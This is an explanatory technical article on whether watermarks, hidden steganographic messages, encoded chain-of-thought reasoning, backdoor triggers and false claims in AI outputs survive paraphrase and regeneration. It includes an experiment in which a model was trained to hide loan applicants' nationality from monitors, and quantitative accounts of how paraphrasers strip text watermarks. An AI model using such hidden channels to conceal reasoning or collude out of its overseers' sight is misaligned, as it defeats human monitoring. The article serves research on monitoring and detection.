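# What survives paraphrase and regeneration: testing what watermarks, backdoors, hidden messages and deception are made of

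## What are the two kinds of transformation, and what do they test?

An AI model's text or images can carry more than their plain content. A company may mark its model's writing so that it can recognise it later. A model may pass on information that most readers don't notice, or state something false. Researchers investigate what such a signal is made of by changing the output and checking whether the signal survives. Some changes, such as paraphrasing a text, keep the content and alter its form. Others discard some or all of the output and have a generative model replace it. A signal can sit in the exact form of an output, in its meaning, or in the model that produced it, and each kind of change disturbs a different set of these places.

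Suppose someone asks a company's language model to summarise a maintenance log, and it writes: "The crew inspected the bridge on Monday. It found large cracks in two bolts and replaced both." This summary contains three signals. First, the company's software biased the choice of words so that a detector with the right key can recognise the text as the model's. Second, the word "large", used where "big" would have worked equally well, stands for a 1 in a code that the model shares with another reader. Third, the claim that the crew replaced both bolts is false, because the log records only one new bolt.

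Now a second model paraphrases the summary: "On Monday workers examined the bridge, discovered two badly cracked bolts and put in new ones." This removes most of the company's mark, because the second model chose its words without the key. It also removes the hidden bit, since neither "large" nor "big" appears. The false claim remains, because a good paraphrase keeps what the original says even when it is wrong.

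Suppose instead that the first model summarises the same log again. The new text may share few phrases with the old one, but it still carries the company's mark, because the software biases everything the model writes. The hidden bit reappears if the model habitually encodes it; otherwise the new text gives a random bit. The claim about the second bolt is less predictable. The model will tend to repeat the claim if it misreads logs of this sort or if training has pushed it towards overstating repairs, but a chance error in one sample will probably not recur. The paraphrase tested whether each signal depended on the wording, while the fresh sample tests whether the model and its instructions produce the signal again.

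### The signals

A *signal* here is any property of an output that a safety measure tries to detect, remove or preserve. Its *carrier* is the feature that holds it, such as word choice, layout, meaning or pixel noise.

The company's mark is a *watermark*, a statistical pattern deliberately added to a model's output so that a detector can recognise it. The dominant design for text is the "green list", described in *Linguistic Holonomy and Statistical Watermarks* (2026). At each step, the software uses a secret key and the last few tokens (words or pieces of words) to pick a pseudo-random part of the vocabulary as green, then raises the odds of those tokens. The detector counts the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of ordinary text contain about 100 green ones, give or take 7, so a text with 150 is seven standard deviations above chance. The seventeen-word bridge summary,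 with the same proportion of green words, would be only about two standard deviations above chance, which is weak evidence of a watermark. Such marks are in wide use. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind deployed one called SynthID-Text in its Gemini models and that Anthropic later adopted a version for Claude.

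Using the choice between "large" and "big" to encode a message is *steganography*, which means hiding a message (the *payload*) in an innocent-looking text or image. A model can also hide a message for its own later use. Many language models write out a passage of reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and people or other programs can monitor it for signs of trouble. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) studies *encoded reasoning*, in which the chain of thought contains useful steps that its readers cannot see.

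How much a text hides depends on who is reading it. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) measures this by comparing two readers of similar ability, only one of whom knows the code. Both attempt a task, first without the text and then with it. The *steganographic gap* is the improvement in the score of the reader who knows the code minus the improvement in the other reader's score. If the text raises the first reader's score from 50 to 90 per cent correct and the second's from 50 to 60, the gap is 30 percentage points. A text that helps both equally has a gap of zero, even if it reads oddly.

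In two further cases, the researcher transforms what goes into a model, either its input or its training data. A *backdoor* is a behaviour that someone has planted in a model, and its *trigger* is the input pattern that sets off the behaviour, such as a rare word or a small patch of pixels. *Purification* adds noise to an input and then removes the noise with a generative model, in the hope of removing the trigger too. In *subliminal learning*, a student model acquires a trait of its teacher from data that do not visibly express the trait.

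### A scale of transformations

A *faithful*, or semantic-preserving, transformation changes the form of an output but keeps its content. A *regenerative* transformation discards part of the output and samples a replacement from a generative model. The common procedures can be roughly ordered by how much of the source they keep.

| Transformation | What reaches the result | What is new |
|---|---|---|
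| Clean-up of formatting | Every word, in order | Spacing, characters, layout |
| Paraphrase | The meaning, and often some phrases | Wording and sentence structure |
| Reconstruction by an autoencoder | A compressed code of the input | Detail that the code left out |
| Noising and denoising | Whatever the noise left legible | Anything from fine detail to the whole |
| Rewriting from a summary | The points in the summary | Wording, order and all other detail |
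| Resampling from the prompt | None of the output, only the prompt and the model | The whole output |
| Training a new model on the outputs | Regularities across many outputs | The model, and everything it writes |

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input into a short code and rebuilds the input from it. *Resampling* means drawing a new output from the same model and starting point. If the starting point is partway through an answer, the text up to there stays and the model generates only a new continuation. Yossef and colleagues point out that the prompt usually specifies some of an output's content and the model generates the rest at random, and that someone who sees only the output cannot tell which is which. Even a complete resample therefore repeats the content the prompt specifies and redraws only the rest. In the bridge example, the log and the instruction fix that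 there was an inspection, but the summary may or may not mention the day.

The first three rows can't be cleanly separated from the rest as "faithful" versus "regenerative", because some of the procedures have features of both. A *paraphraser* is nowadays a language model instructed to keep the meaning, and its rewrite is partly random and carries the model's own habits of phrase. Roger and Greenblatt used GPT-3.5-Turbo as a paraphraser in two versions. One was instructed to keep all the semantic information in an answer. The other also received the question and was instructed to keep only what was relevant to it, which is closer to summarizing. Paraphrasing a paraphrase can lose a little more each time, and researchers have chained as many as five. Some autoencoders are also random. The common variational kind turns the input into a range of possible codes and draws one at random.

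Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, show the continuity best. They can also start from a real picture with some noise added. *SDEdit* (2021), which used this method to turn rough coloured strokes into realistic images, reports that adding more noise makes the result more realistic but less faithful to the strokes, until the model produces a random realistic image. The same procedure can therefore make anything from a light retouch to a new picture, depending on the amount of noise.

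In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) added different amounts of noise to ImageNet pictures and had a diffusion model restore them. With little noise, only local details changed, such as a leopard's eyes. Roughly halfway through the noising process, the class of the picture (leopard, dog, car) suddenly stopped matching the original. They also ran 10,000 images and their restored versions through an image classifier and compared its internal activity layer by layer. The final layers, which register what the picture is of, diverged sharply at the threshold. The early layers, which register edges and textures, diverged smoothly, and past the threshold they matched the original best. For example, a dog became a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears, and a car became a sofa with armrests shaped like the car's headlights.

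This goes against an earlier view that heavy noise preserves only the large features of a picture. The table's rows are ordered by how much of the source is kept, from more to less. That order is not a neat progression from changes in form to changes in meaning, because a process can lose the subject of a picture and keep some of its details. A signal in those details could in principle survive the loss of the subject.

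Text behaves in a comparable way. In *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024), Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues masked some of the words in Wikipedia text, had a diffusion language model fill the blanks, and measured which words changed together. The blocks of words that changed together were largest at an intermediate level of masking, as one would expect if the model were replacing whole ideas rather than single words. In an artificial grammar, where the exact answer can be computed, the blocks were largest when about 30 per cent of the symbols were masked, the same point at which the overall class of the string was lost. Real text has no such labelled class, so the parallel is qualitative.

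The term "regeneration" causes confusion here because papers on image watermarks use it for a process that aims at a close copy. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a "regeneration attack" that aims to return the same picture without the mark. The paper also notes that purification is much the same operation, but used for defence instead of attack. Such a process belongs with reconstruction and light denoising in the table. It has little in common with asking the generator for another picture from the same prompt.

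### Faithful to what?

A transformation of text is usually expected to preserve its meaning. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) defines paraphrases as two pieces of language with the same meaning that may differ in words and structure. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" are paraphrases with no words in common, while deleting one "not" from a sentence can reverse its meaning. Other cases depend on context. "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" are interchangeable in most conversations, but someone can dislike chihuahuas and love dogs. "We met at the club" means the same as "We met at the nightclub" only if the speaker did not mean a sports club. Paraphrasing a page involves dozens of such choices, and some go wrong. In one test by Anwar and colleagues, a rewrite changed "12 years" to "a decade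 and a half".

Two images can count as similar by at least two standards. The strict one is closeness in pixel values. Zhao and colleagues use it to define an invisible watermark as one that keeps the marked image within a fixed distance of the original, measured, for example, by the summed squared difference of pixel values. The looser standard requires only that the picture look similar and show similar things. An image can easily meet the looser standard but not the strict one, because saving a photograph in a compressed format or cropping its edge changes nearly every pixel value but leaves the scene as it was.

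Yossef and colleagues make the choice of standard explicit. Their method uses an *embedding*, a function that turns an image into a list of numbers, and counts two images as the same content if their lists are close. An embedding can be built on layout or on style, in which case it tolerates changes in the other, and neither choice is the correct one. The embedding also lets them measure how much resampling changes the content. Their measure, *semantic entropy*, is minus the logarithm of the probability that two images drawn independently from the same prompt land within a chosen distance of each other. It is zero if every draw amounts to the same picture, and it grows as the draws spread out. When a prompt has very low semantic entropy, a fresh sample changes the content hardly more than a paraphrase does.

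### Three channels in text

Where exactly can a hidden message sit in a text? Anwar and colleagues distinguish three places.

A *structural* channel uses formatting or the representation of characters. For example, a Cyrillic "а" looks identical to a Latin "a" on the screen, but a computer treats it as a different character. Structural channels are older than language models. In *On The Limits of Steganography*, Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) report that Margaret Thatcher, annoyed by leaks of cabinet papers in the 1980s, apparently had the government's word processors encode each machine's identity in the spacing between words.

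A *syntactic* channel carries a message in the choice between wordings that mean the same thing, such as "large" and "big" in the bridge summary. The green-list watermark also uses these choices, but to identify the author rather than to deliver a message.

A *semantic* channel carries information in the meaning of the text, so the wording need not be unusual. For example, a model that summarises loan applications could mention the applicant's education only when a hidden condition holds, or describe the same job as steady in one case and as a dead end in another.

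Retyping a text in plain characters closes most structural channels but leaves syntactic and semantic channels open. A thorough paraphrase can close syntactic channels. A faithful paraphrase cannot close a semantic channel, because the payload is part of the meaning it must preserve. Closing a semantic channel requires dropping or regenerating content, as the transformations further down the table do.

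### The warden who edits

The idea of altering a message to destroy whatever it hides comes from espionage and arms control. Anderson and Petitcolas trace the scientific study of it to Gustavus Simmons, who presented the *prisoners' problem* in 1983 (the paper came out in 1984). Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads their letters and will stop the exchange if anything looks like a secret, so they have to hide the plan in letters that seem harmless. The story stood in for a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to report, for example, the number of missiles, and each side needed to be sure that the other's sensors were not also secretly transmitting the missiles' location.

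A passive warden only reads messages. *Subliminalfree Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) introduced the term *active warden* for one who also intervenes, and credited Simmons with a similar earlier idea. Desmedt's scheme resembles a regenerative transformation. To prove that a message is genuine, the sender has to supply numbers that depend partly on a free choice, and could hide a secret in that choice. The warden mixes in a random number of his own before passing the numbers on. The receiver can still verify the message, but the warden's choice has replaced the sender's, so any secret hidden there is lost.

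Postal censors had long done the same by hand. Anderson and Petitcolas repeat a story in which a censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the recipient replied by asking whether father was dead or deceased. The paraphrase kept the telegram's ordinary meaning but broke a message that depended on the exact word.

A warden can change a signal only as far as its users will accept. In *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) proposed the term *minimal requisite fidelity* for the level at which users still accept the signal but a covert message no longer gets through. This level is fairly easy to find for internet traffic, because published specifications fix what each field of a data packet means. A warden can therefore overwrite everything the receiver does not need, and Fisk and colleagues conclude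 that this can eliminate certain covert channels completely. Images have no such specification, so the limit depends on human perception. Prose is much the same, and its limit depends on what the reader needs. A clerk who sorts loan applications may not mind if a summary rounds an income to the nearest thousand, but an auditor who checks the file against the tax return will.

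## What follows when a signal survives, and when it disappears?

If a signal survives a transformation, whatever the transformation kept must have been enough to carry it. If the signal disappears, that is much weaker evidence that it depended on what the transformation removed, because a signal can also disappear when the transformation damages the content or when the detector can't read the new version.

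### What survival shows

The argument from survival uses *mutual information*, which measures how much one thing reveals about another, usually in bits. Suppose someone flips a fair coin and then writes a text. The text carries one bit about the coin if a reader can work out from it how the coin landed, zero bits if the reader can only guess, and something in between if it gives partial evidence.

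Let X be a model's output, such as the bridge summary. W is the signal, meaning whatever the detector is trying to learn from X. It could be a hidden bit, or simply the answer to whether the text has a watermark. S(X) is the content of X, which is whatever the researcher has decided that a faithful change must keep. T(X) is the transformed output, and I(W; T(X)) is the mutual information between the signal and that output. If the transformation uses only S(X), along with random choices that have nothing to do with W, then

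I(W; T(X)) ≤ I(W; S(X)).

This is a case of the *data processing inequality*, a basic theorem of information theory. The transformed output can't reveal more about the signal than the content did, because anyone who has the content could carry out the transformation themselves and would learn nothing further about W from the result. The proof is short. Writing S and T for S(X) and T(X), one can split the information that they jointly give about W in two ways:

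I(W; S) + I(W; T | S) = I(W; T) + I(W; S | T).

The term I(W; T | S) is the information about the signal that the transformed output adds once the content is known, and it is zero. Since I(W; S | T) can't be negative, I(W; T) can't exceed I(W; S). So if a detector beats chance on the transformed output, the content carried some information about the signal.

A closely related theorem, from Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, limits how large a hidden message can survive paraphrase. It assumes a model that first picks a meaning and then picks words for it, and an ideal paraphraser that replaces the words with new ones for the same meaning. The hidden message that gets through can then be no larger than the entropy of the meaning, which is the average number of bits needed to specify what the model chose to say. If a prompt allows eight equally likely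 answers, the entropy is three bits, so no code can get more than three bits per answer past the paraphraser. They argue that real codes will fall short of this limit, partly because words don't always identify a meaning. For example, "She has wings" could describe a bird or be a metaphor.

All of this depends on the transformation using only the content, but a real paraphraser works from the whole text and can copy any part of it. Anwar and colleagues trained a language model to hide a loan applicant's nationality in a summary of the application. In one version, the model wrote the headings in capitals for English applicants and in lower case for Welsh ones. A mild paraphraser left this code fully readable, although the case of a heading isn't part of the meaning. Survival therefore shows only that the signal was in something the transformation kept. To conclude that the signal was in the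 meaning, a researcher also needs evidence that the transformation kept little else.

Resampling from the same model also breaks the argument, but for a different reason, because the new output can get the signal from something other than the old output. The company's watermark, for example, reappears in a fresh summary of the same log. A signal that survives resampling therefore points to the model or the prompt as its source.

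### One bit in a word, one bit in a fact

Suppose the writer of the bridge summary flips two fair coins. The writer uses the first to choose whether to call the cracks "large" or "big", and the second to choose whether to say that the crew began the inspection on Monday or that the crew finished it on Monday, both of which are true. A reader who knows the code can recover both results from the original summary.

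Now a paraphraser rewrites the summary. In 90 per cent of cases it picks the word for the size of the cracks at random, and in the other 10 per cent it copies the original word. The reader is right in all of the copied cases and half of the others, which makes 10 + 45 = 55 per cent. The paraphraser keeps the correct fact in 98 per cent of cases and swaps "began" and "finished" in the other 2 per cent.

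If a reader of the text guesses a fair coin flip correctly with probability p, and is as likely to mistake heads for tails as tails for heads, the text carries 1 − H(p) bits about the flip, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| Version of the summary | Coin in the word | Coin in the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% correct, 1 bit | 100% correct, 1 bit |
| Paraphrase | 55% correct, 0.007 bits | 98% correct, 0.86 bits |
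| New text from the topic alone | 50% correct, 0 bits | 50% correct, 0 bits |

For the last row, another model receives only the topic, "a bridge inspection", not the summary. Its text may well mention when the inspection began, but neither coin influenced that.

An ideal paraphraser would have left no information about the coin in the word choice. The remaining 0.007 bits are there because this paraphraser sometimes copies the original word, so they are not evidence that the word choice was part of the meaning. But if the writer repeats the same bit in a thousand summaries, a reader who takes a majority vote will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. It is therefore better to report how much of a signal survived than whether it did, particularly for signals such as watermarks that spread over hundreds of words.

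### Why disappearance shows less

A researcher who concludes from a signal's disappearance that form carried it has to make two assumptions. The first is that the transformation kept all of the content. If it did, S(X) can be recovered from T(X), and the inequality also holds in the other direction. The transformed output then carries exactly as much information about the signal as the content did, and any information lost was in the form. The second assumption is that the detector finds everything that is left. A detector's verdict is itself a processed version of T(X), so its success rate sets a lower limit on the surviving information but no upper limit.

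Both assumptions fail in the loan experiment. Anwar and colleagues tested the heading code and five others, running a thousand summaries per code through both the mild paraphraser and a more aggressive one. They had constructed the data so that nationality determined the correct decision on every loan. A decoder that could read the code was therefore always right, while the applicant's finances alone gave the right answer only about 70 per cent of the time.

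The aggressive paraphraser cut the decoder's accuracy on the heading code from 100 to 61 per cent, but it also damaged the content. A language model compared a sample of originals and paraphrases and flagged 16 per cent of the aggressive paraphrases as having lost or changed something relevant, against 3 per cent of the mild ones. One paraphrase turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses of the same amount. If a decoder makes worse decisions after such a rewrite, the rewrite may have removed the code, damaged the facts, or both.

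Another code used the word "employment" for English applicants and "job" for Welsh ones. After the aggressive paraphrase, the decoder was right only 38 per cent of the time, well below the 50 per cent that guessing would give. Reversing its answers would have given the right one 62 per cent of the time, so if the two groups were about equally common, some of the signal survived and the decoder was misreading it. One possible reason is that a paraphraser trying to change the wording will often replace each of these words with the other. A decoder given some paraphrased examples could have learned to allow for this.

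A detector can also find a signal in a processed text that it missed in the original. Processing can't add information, but it can make existing information easier for a limited reader to use, as decryption does.

### The best guess and the random sample

How reconstruction changes a signal depends on whether it aims for the closest match to the original or for a realistic result. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that these aims conflict when a program restores damaged images. *Distortion* is the average difference between a restored image and its original. *Perceptual quality* is how closely the restored images, taken as a group, match the statistics of real ones, whether or not each resembles its own original. Near the limit of what is possible, a program can reduce distortion only by making its output less like real images. This holds for every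 measure of distortion, including those that compare images by content instead of pixel by pixel.

Their simplest example replaces the image with a single number. The original, X, comes from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The restorer sees Y, which is X plus random noise of the same variance. The guess with the smallest average squared error is Y/2, and that error is 0.5. But these guesses vary less than the originals, with a variance of 0.5 instead of 1. In a photograph, the same effect appears as blur, because the best guess averages over all the pictures that could have produced the noisy one.

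The alternative is to draw a random value from the originals that could have produced Y, in proportion to their probability given Y. These *posterior samples* have the right variance of 1, but their squared error is 1.0, twice that of the best guess. Blau and Michaeli show that this factor is always exactly two for squared error. Dividing Y by √2 also gives a variance of 1, with an error of only 0.59, so sampling is not the most accurate way to get the right spread. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives a general formula for the least possible squared error, D(P) = D* + (P* − P)², which was first proved in 2021. D* is the error of the best guess, P* is the distance between the distribution of best guesses and that of the originals, and P is the largest distance allowed, up to P*. In the example, P* is the difference between the two standard deviations, 1 − 0.71, so a perfect match (P = 0) has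 an error of 0.5 + 0.29² = 0.59.

Suppose someone uses a secret key to nudge a large number of such values up or down by a tiny amount, and a detector with the key adds up the nudges. A restorer with no information about this pattern halves its strength, whether it returns the best guess or a posterior sample. The best guess shrinks everything else as well, so the pattern stands out from its surroundings as much as it did in the noisy version, and the detector needs twice as many values as in the original to reach the same confidence. A posterior sample brings the surroundings back to full strength with new random detail but leaves the pattern at half, so the detector needs four times as many values as in the original.

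The difference grows where the originals vary less, as pixels do in a clear sky. If the variance is 0.01 instead of 1, the detector needs about 100 times as many values after a best guess as it would on the originals, and about 10,000 times as many after a sample. In this example, adding noise and sampling a replacement removes much more of a pattern than adding the same noise and taking the best guess. Only a detector that adjusts to the new scale would show this difference, because both methods reduce the pattern's absolute size and a detector with a threshold set for the originals might miss it in either case.

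Real images are not independent normal values, and a trained denoiser can completely remove a pattern that resembles nothing in its training data. A reconstruction that looks for the single most probable original also favours the typical over the rare, whether or not the rare thing is a planted signal. Blau and Michaeli added noise to grids of handwritten digits in which one square in eleven was blank. As the noise increased, the most probable reconstruction filled up with blanks, because a blank square was far more common than any single image of a digit.

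### What the transforming model adds

The paraphraser in the two-coin example chose its words at random, but real models favour certain wordings, which leave traces in their text. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier to tell which of eight language models had written a text. When the models only rewrote passages supplied by the researchers, the classifier identified the right model 36 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance. All eight models rewrote the same passages, so the differences came from the rewriting. The traces were much fainter than in free writing, where the classifier was right 95 per cent of the time for arguments and advice.

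The problem would be hard to avoid by finding a neutral model. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained models from scratch on the same data. A classifier could tell their outputs apart better than chance, even when the models differed only in training details such as the random seed or data order.

If a paraphraser's habits are unrelated to W, they can't add information about it, but they can mislead a detector. For example, if a paraphraser always writes "large", every paraphrase decodes as a 1. A researcher who tested only summaries that hid a 1 would conclude that the code survived perfectly, even though the paraphraser had erased it. Similarly, human-written text will show the habits of machine writing after a language model paraphrases it, and it may show a watermark if the model watermarks its output. A model trained on the paraphrases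 may also pick up some of the paraphraser's traits.

Image reconstruction leaves traces too. Blau and Michaeli give the success rate of the best possible detector of restored images as ½ + ½d when half of the images it sees are real. Here d is the total variation distance between the distributions of real and restored images, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For the best guesses in the normal example, d is about 0.17, so the detector would be right 58 per cent of the time from a single value and almost always from a thousand. With perfect posterior samples, d would be 0 and the detector would be right only half the time.

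### The controls a sound test needs

Five controls deal with most of these problems.

1. Decode the signal before transforming anything. If the detector already fails on the original, its failure on the new version means nothing. In the loan experiment the decoder read all six codes perfectly at the start, so its later errors must have come from the paraphrasing.

2. Check that the transformation kept the content. The check should cover the facts that matter for the task, such as amounts, dates and negations. A similarity score from an embedding is not enough, because embeddings that are meant to capture meaning also register form. When Modarres and colleagues removed formatting, capitals and punctuation but left every word in place, a classifier that used only such an embedding fell from 61 to 51 per cent.

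3. Put unmarked outputs through the same transformation. This shows how often the detector raises a false alarm on transformed text, and how much harm the transformation does when there is no signal to remove. Roger and Greenblatt found in 2023 that paraphrasing answers with nothing hidden in them lowered performance by 8 per cent on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, but hardly at all on a set of algebra problems. Averages can conceal such harm. Anwar and colleagues passed 2,000 summaries without any code through their aggressive paraphraser, and the accuracy of loan decisions based on them fell only from 69 to 66 per cent. But accuracy on applications that deserved rejection fell from 67 to 59 per cent, while accuracy on those that deserved acceptance rose from 71 to 74. The vaguer wording had dropped some of the bad news.

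4. Use several strengths. A single paraphraser gives one point, and the heading code would have looked indestructible or fragile depending on which paraphraser the researchers happened to choose. With several strengths, one can compare the decline of the signal with the decline of the content. A signal that fades while the content check stays level was probably in the form. If both fall together, the test can't separate them.

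5. Retrain the detector on transformed outputs, and test it on examples it has not seen. Otherwise the test measures whether the old detector still works, which matters to someone who relies on that detector but does not settle whether the signal is gone.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, used the last two controls. They trained classifiers to tell apart the outputs of five chat models from 2024, then had another model rewrite the outputs and trained new classifiers on the results. With chance at 20 per cent, accuracy was about 97 per cent on the originals, 91 per cent on paraphrases, 92 per cent on translations into Chinese and 58 per cent on one-paragraph summaries.

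Sun and colleagues conclude from the paraphrases and translations that meaning matters more than exact word choice in identifying a model, but their other results weaken that inference. When they blanked out all the words and kept only formatting such as headings, lists and bold type, a classifier still reached 73 per cent accuracy. A paraphrase or translation that keeps the layout would preserve that signal. In a newer experiment by Modarres and colleagues, paraphrasing whole answers lowered a classifier's accuracy from 81 to 72 per cent. Trimming the first and last words of the paraphrases and removing formatting, capitals and punctuation lowered it further, to 56 per cent, so a good part of what had survived the paraphrase was form. The 58 per cent accuracy on summaries is better evidence that the models differ in the content they include, because a one-paragraph summary discards nearly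 all of the original layout and most of the wording.

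## Do text watermarks and other marks of machine authorship survive paraphrase?

A thorough paraphrase removes most of a watermark that depends on word choice. Watermarks that depend on the meaning of sentences survive much better, but they take more computation and influence what the model says. Paraphrase also defeats many detectors that look for machine writing without relying on a watermark. However, a company that has kept its model's original text can often recognise a paraphrase of it.

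### The green list, step by step

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the green-list watermark. A language model writes one token at a time. Before each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, then converts the scores into probabilities. The watermarking software runs just before this conversion.

1. It puts the previous token through a hash function, which returns a number that looks random but is always the same for the same token and key.
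2. It uses that number to pick a share *g* of the vocabulary as green.
3. It adds a fixed bonus to the logit of every green token.

The model then draws its next token from the altered probabilities. A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by about 7.4. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green and all tokens were equally likely before the bonus, about 71 per cent of the tokens chosen will be green. If one token is already almost certain, as "Obama" is after "Barack", the bonus changes very little. The watermark therefore builds up only where several tokens are plausible, and it is very weak in a line of computer code or a famous quotation.

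The detector doesn't need the model. It repeats the first two steps for each token in the text and counts the green ones. If G is that count and T is the length of the text in tokens, the score is

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g)).

Here gT is the average number of green tokens in unmarked text of length T, and the square root is the standard deviation. With g = 0.25 and T = 200, unmarked text contains an average of 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.12. A text in which 60 per cent of the tokens are green contains 120, which is 70 more than average, so z is 70 divided by 6.12, or 11.4.

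Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at z = 4, which unmarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000. The detector identified 98.4 per cent of about 500 marked passages of 200 tokens. In most of the passages it missed, the model had little choice of words. These were typically near-copies of memorised human text.

### What a paraphrase does to the count

Suppose a paraphraser keeps each word of the 200-word text with probability 0.6 and replaces the others without knowing the key. (For simplicity, each word here is one token.) The detector uses the previous word to work out which words are green, so the mark is preserved only where a word and the one before it both survive. This happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Of the words in those places, 60 per cent are still green, while 25 per cent of the rest are green by chance. The paraphrase therefore contains about 75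 green words, and z falls from 11.4 to 4.1.

Some watermarks use more of the preceding text to choose the green list, while Unigram uses none and keeps the same list throughout. The table shows how much this difference matters.

| Preceding words that set the green list | Chance that a word and its context survive | z after the paraphrase | Words needed for z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 6.9 | 70 |
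| One | 36% | 4.1 | 190 |
| Four | 8% | 0.9 | 4,050 |

Before the paraphrase, 25 words would have been enough in all three cases.

These figures assume that the paraphraser decides independently whether to keep each word and leaves the length unchanged. Real paraphrasers tend to keep whole phrases, which helps the detector. If the same 120 surviving words came in six unbroken runs of 20, z would be 6.5 with one preceding word and 5.5 with four. But many paraphrasers shorten the text, which hurts the detector because it has fewer words to count.

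A fixed list survives paraphrase best, but it is easier to discover. Someone who collects enough of the model's output can work out which words it favours, and could then avoid them or imitate the mark. A list that changes with every four-word context is much harder to learn, so the designer has to trade secrecy against survival.

Test results broadly match the arithmetic. *Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared ten watermarks under twelve kinds of alteration, with detection thresholds set to falsely flag 1 per cent of unmarked texts. One alteration used Dipper, a paraphrasing model built by Krishna and colleagues in 2023. At a moderate setting, it lowered detection of the original green-list watermark from 99 to 49 per cent, but detection of Unigram only from 99 to 88 per cent. The gap was wider after translation into French and back, which restores many of the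 original words but often changes their neighbours. This left 22 per cent of the green-list texts detectable, compared with 92 per cent of the Unigram texts.

Unigram loses its mark when the paraphraser changes enough of the vocabulary. In *Vaporizer*, Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) measured an average z-score of 8.4 for Unigram texts and −0.5 for unmarked ones. Translating the Unigram texts into French and back lowered their average to 6.0. Paraphrasing them with Pegasus, an older model that rewrites one sentence at a time, lowered it to 0.9. Ng and colleagues report a success rate of 23 per cent for Pegasus, but they count a mark as removed only if z drops below zero. The highest score after Pegasus was 3.5, so a detector using the usual threshold of 4 would have missed every text.

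### How much text a detector needs

In the same year as the original paper, the inventors of the green list examined how it held up against paraphrase. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, argued that paraphrase dilutes the mark but rarely removes it, so a detector with enough text will still find it. If green words occur a fraction ε more often than chance would give, the text must have about

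T = z² (1 − g) / (ε² g)

tokens to reach a score of z. A paraphrase that halves ε makes the detector need four times as much text.

They tested this with Dipper, GPT-3.5 and people. They mostly report the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which is the probability that a random marked text scores higher than a random unmarked one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Before paraphrasing, the AUC was above 0.999. With 200 tokens, paraphrase by either model lowered it by 0.05 to 0.15. With 600 tokens, it stayed above 0.9, although GPT-3.5 had cut those texts to about half their length.

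In the human test, 14 graduate students tried to remove the mark while keeping the meaning and length, with gift certificates offered for the best results. They removed it better than either model did, but the detector still detected it in their versions after about 800 tokens on average, at a threshold that would wrongly flag one unmarked text in 100,000.

The human result is the more impressive of the two, because a detector with a good AUC may still catch very little when false alarms are kept rare. In *SemStamp* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), for example, GPT-3.5 paraphrased news texts of about 200 tokens that carried a green-list watermark. The AUC was 0.83, but the detector caught only 17 per cent of the paraphrases at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. GPT-3.5 is also a weak paraphraser by current standards. Longer texts still make detection easier against a stronger paraphraser,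 but the length required can exceed that of most emails, essays and news stories.

### SynthID-Text and the marks now in use

Gemini's watermark, SynthID-Text, is also in the choice of words. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how it replaces the green list with a tournament. The software combines a secret key with the last four tokens to give every possible next token a series of random scores, each 0 or 1. It draws candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and pairs them off. In each pair, the token with the higher first score advances, and a coin flip settles ties. The software then pairs the winners and compares their second scores, and so on until one token is left. The main experiments used 30 rounds.

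When two different tokens have random scores, at least one of them has a score of 1 in three cases out of four, so the winner of a first-round match has a score of 1 about 75 per cent of the time instead of 50. The detector averages the scores of all the tokens in a text and checks whether the average is higher than chance would explain. A match between two copies of the same token adds no evidence, so this mark is also weak where the model has little choice of next token.

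The tournament's advantage is that it needn't distort the text. With two candidates per match, each token's probability, averaged over all possible random scores, is the same as it would be without the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers in a live trial of about 20 million Gemini responses, and the share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01 percentage points. In a smaller test, the watermark slowed generation by less than 1 per cent.

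Unigram has no comparable advantage against paraphrase. Liang and colleagues found that Dipper lowered its detection from nearly 100 per cent to 50 per cent, almost the same as for the green list. They also had ChatGPT do a single rewrite of texts that each detector had recognised, and detection fell below 30 per cent for every watermark, including Unigram.

Newer models weaken watermarks more when they paraphrase. In *SemField*, Gumma, Majumdar and Poria (2026) had a current open model with 27 billion parameters reword whole texts. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the detectors then recognised 4 to 11 per cent of texts with green-list watermarks and 8 to 11 per cent of those with SynthID-Text watermarks. The original texts came from small models, and the tests used public versions of the watermarks, whose settings may differ from those of commercial systems.

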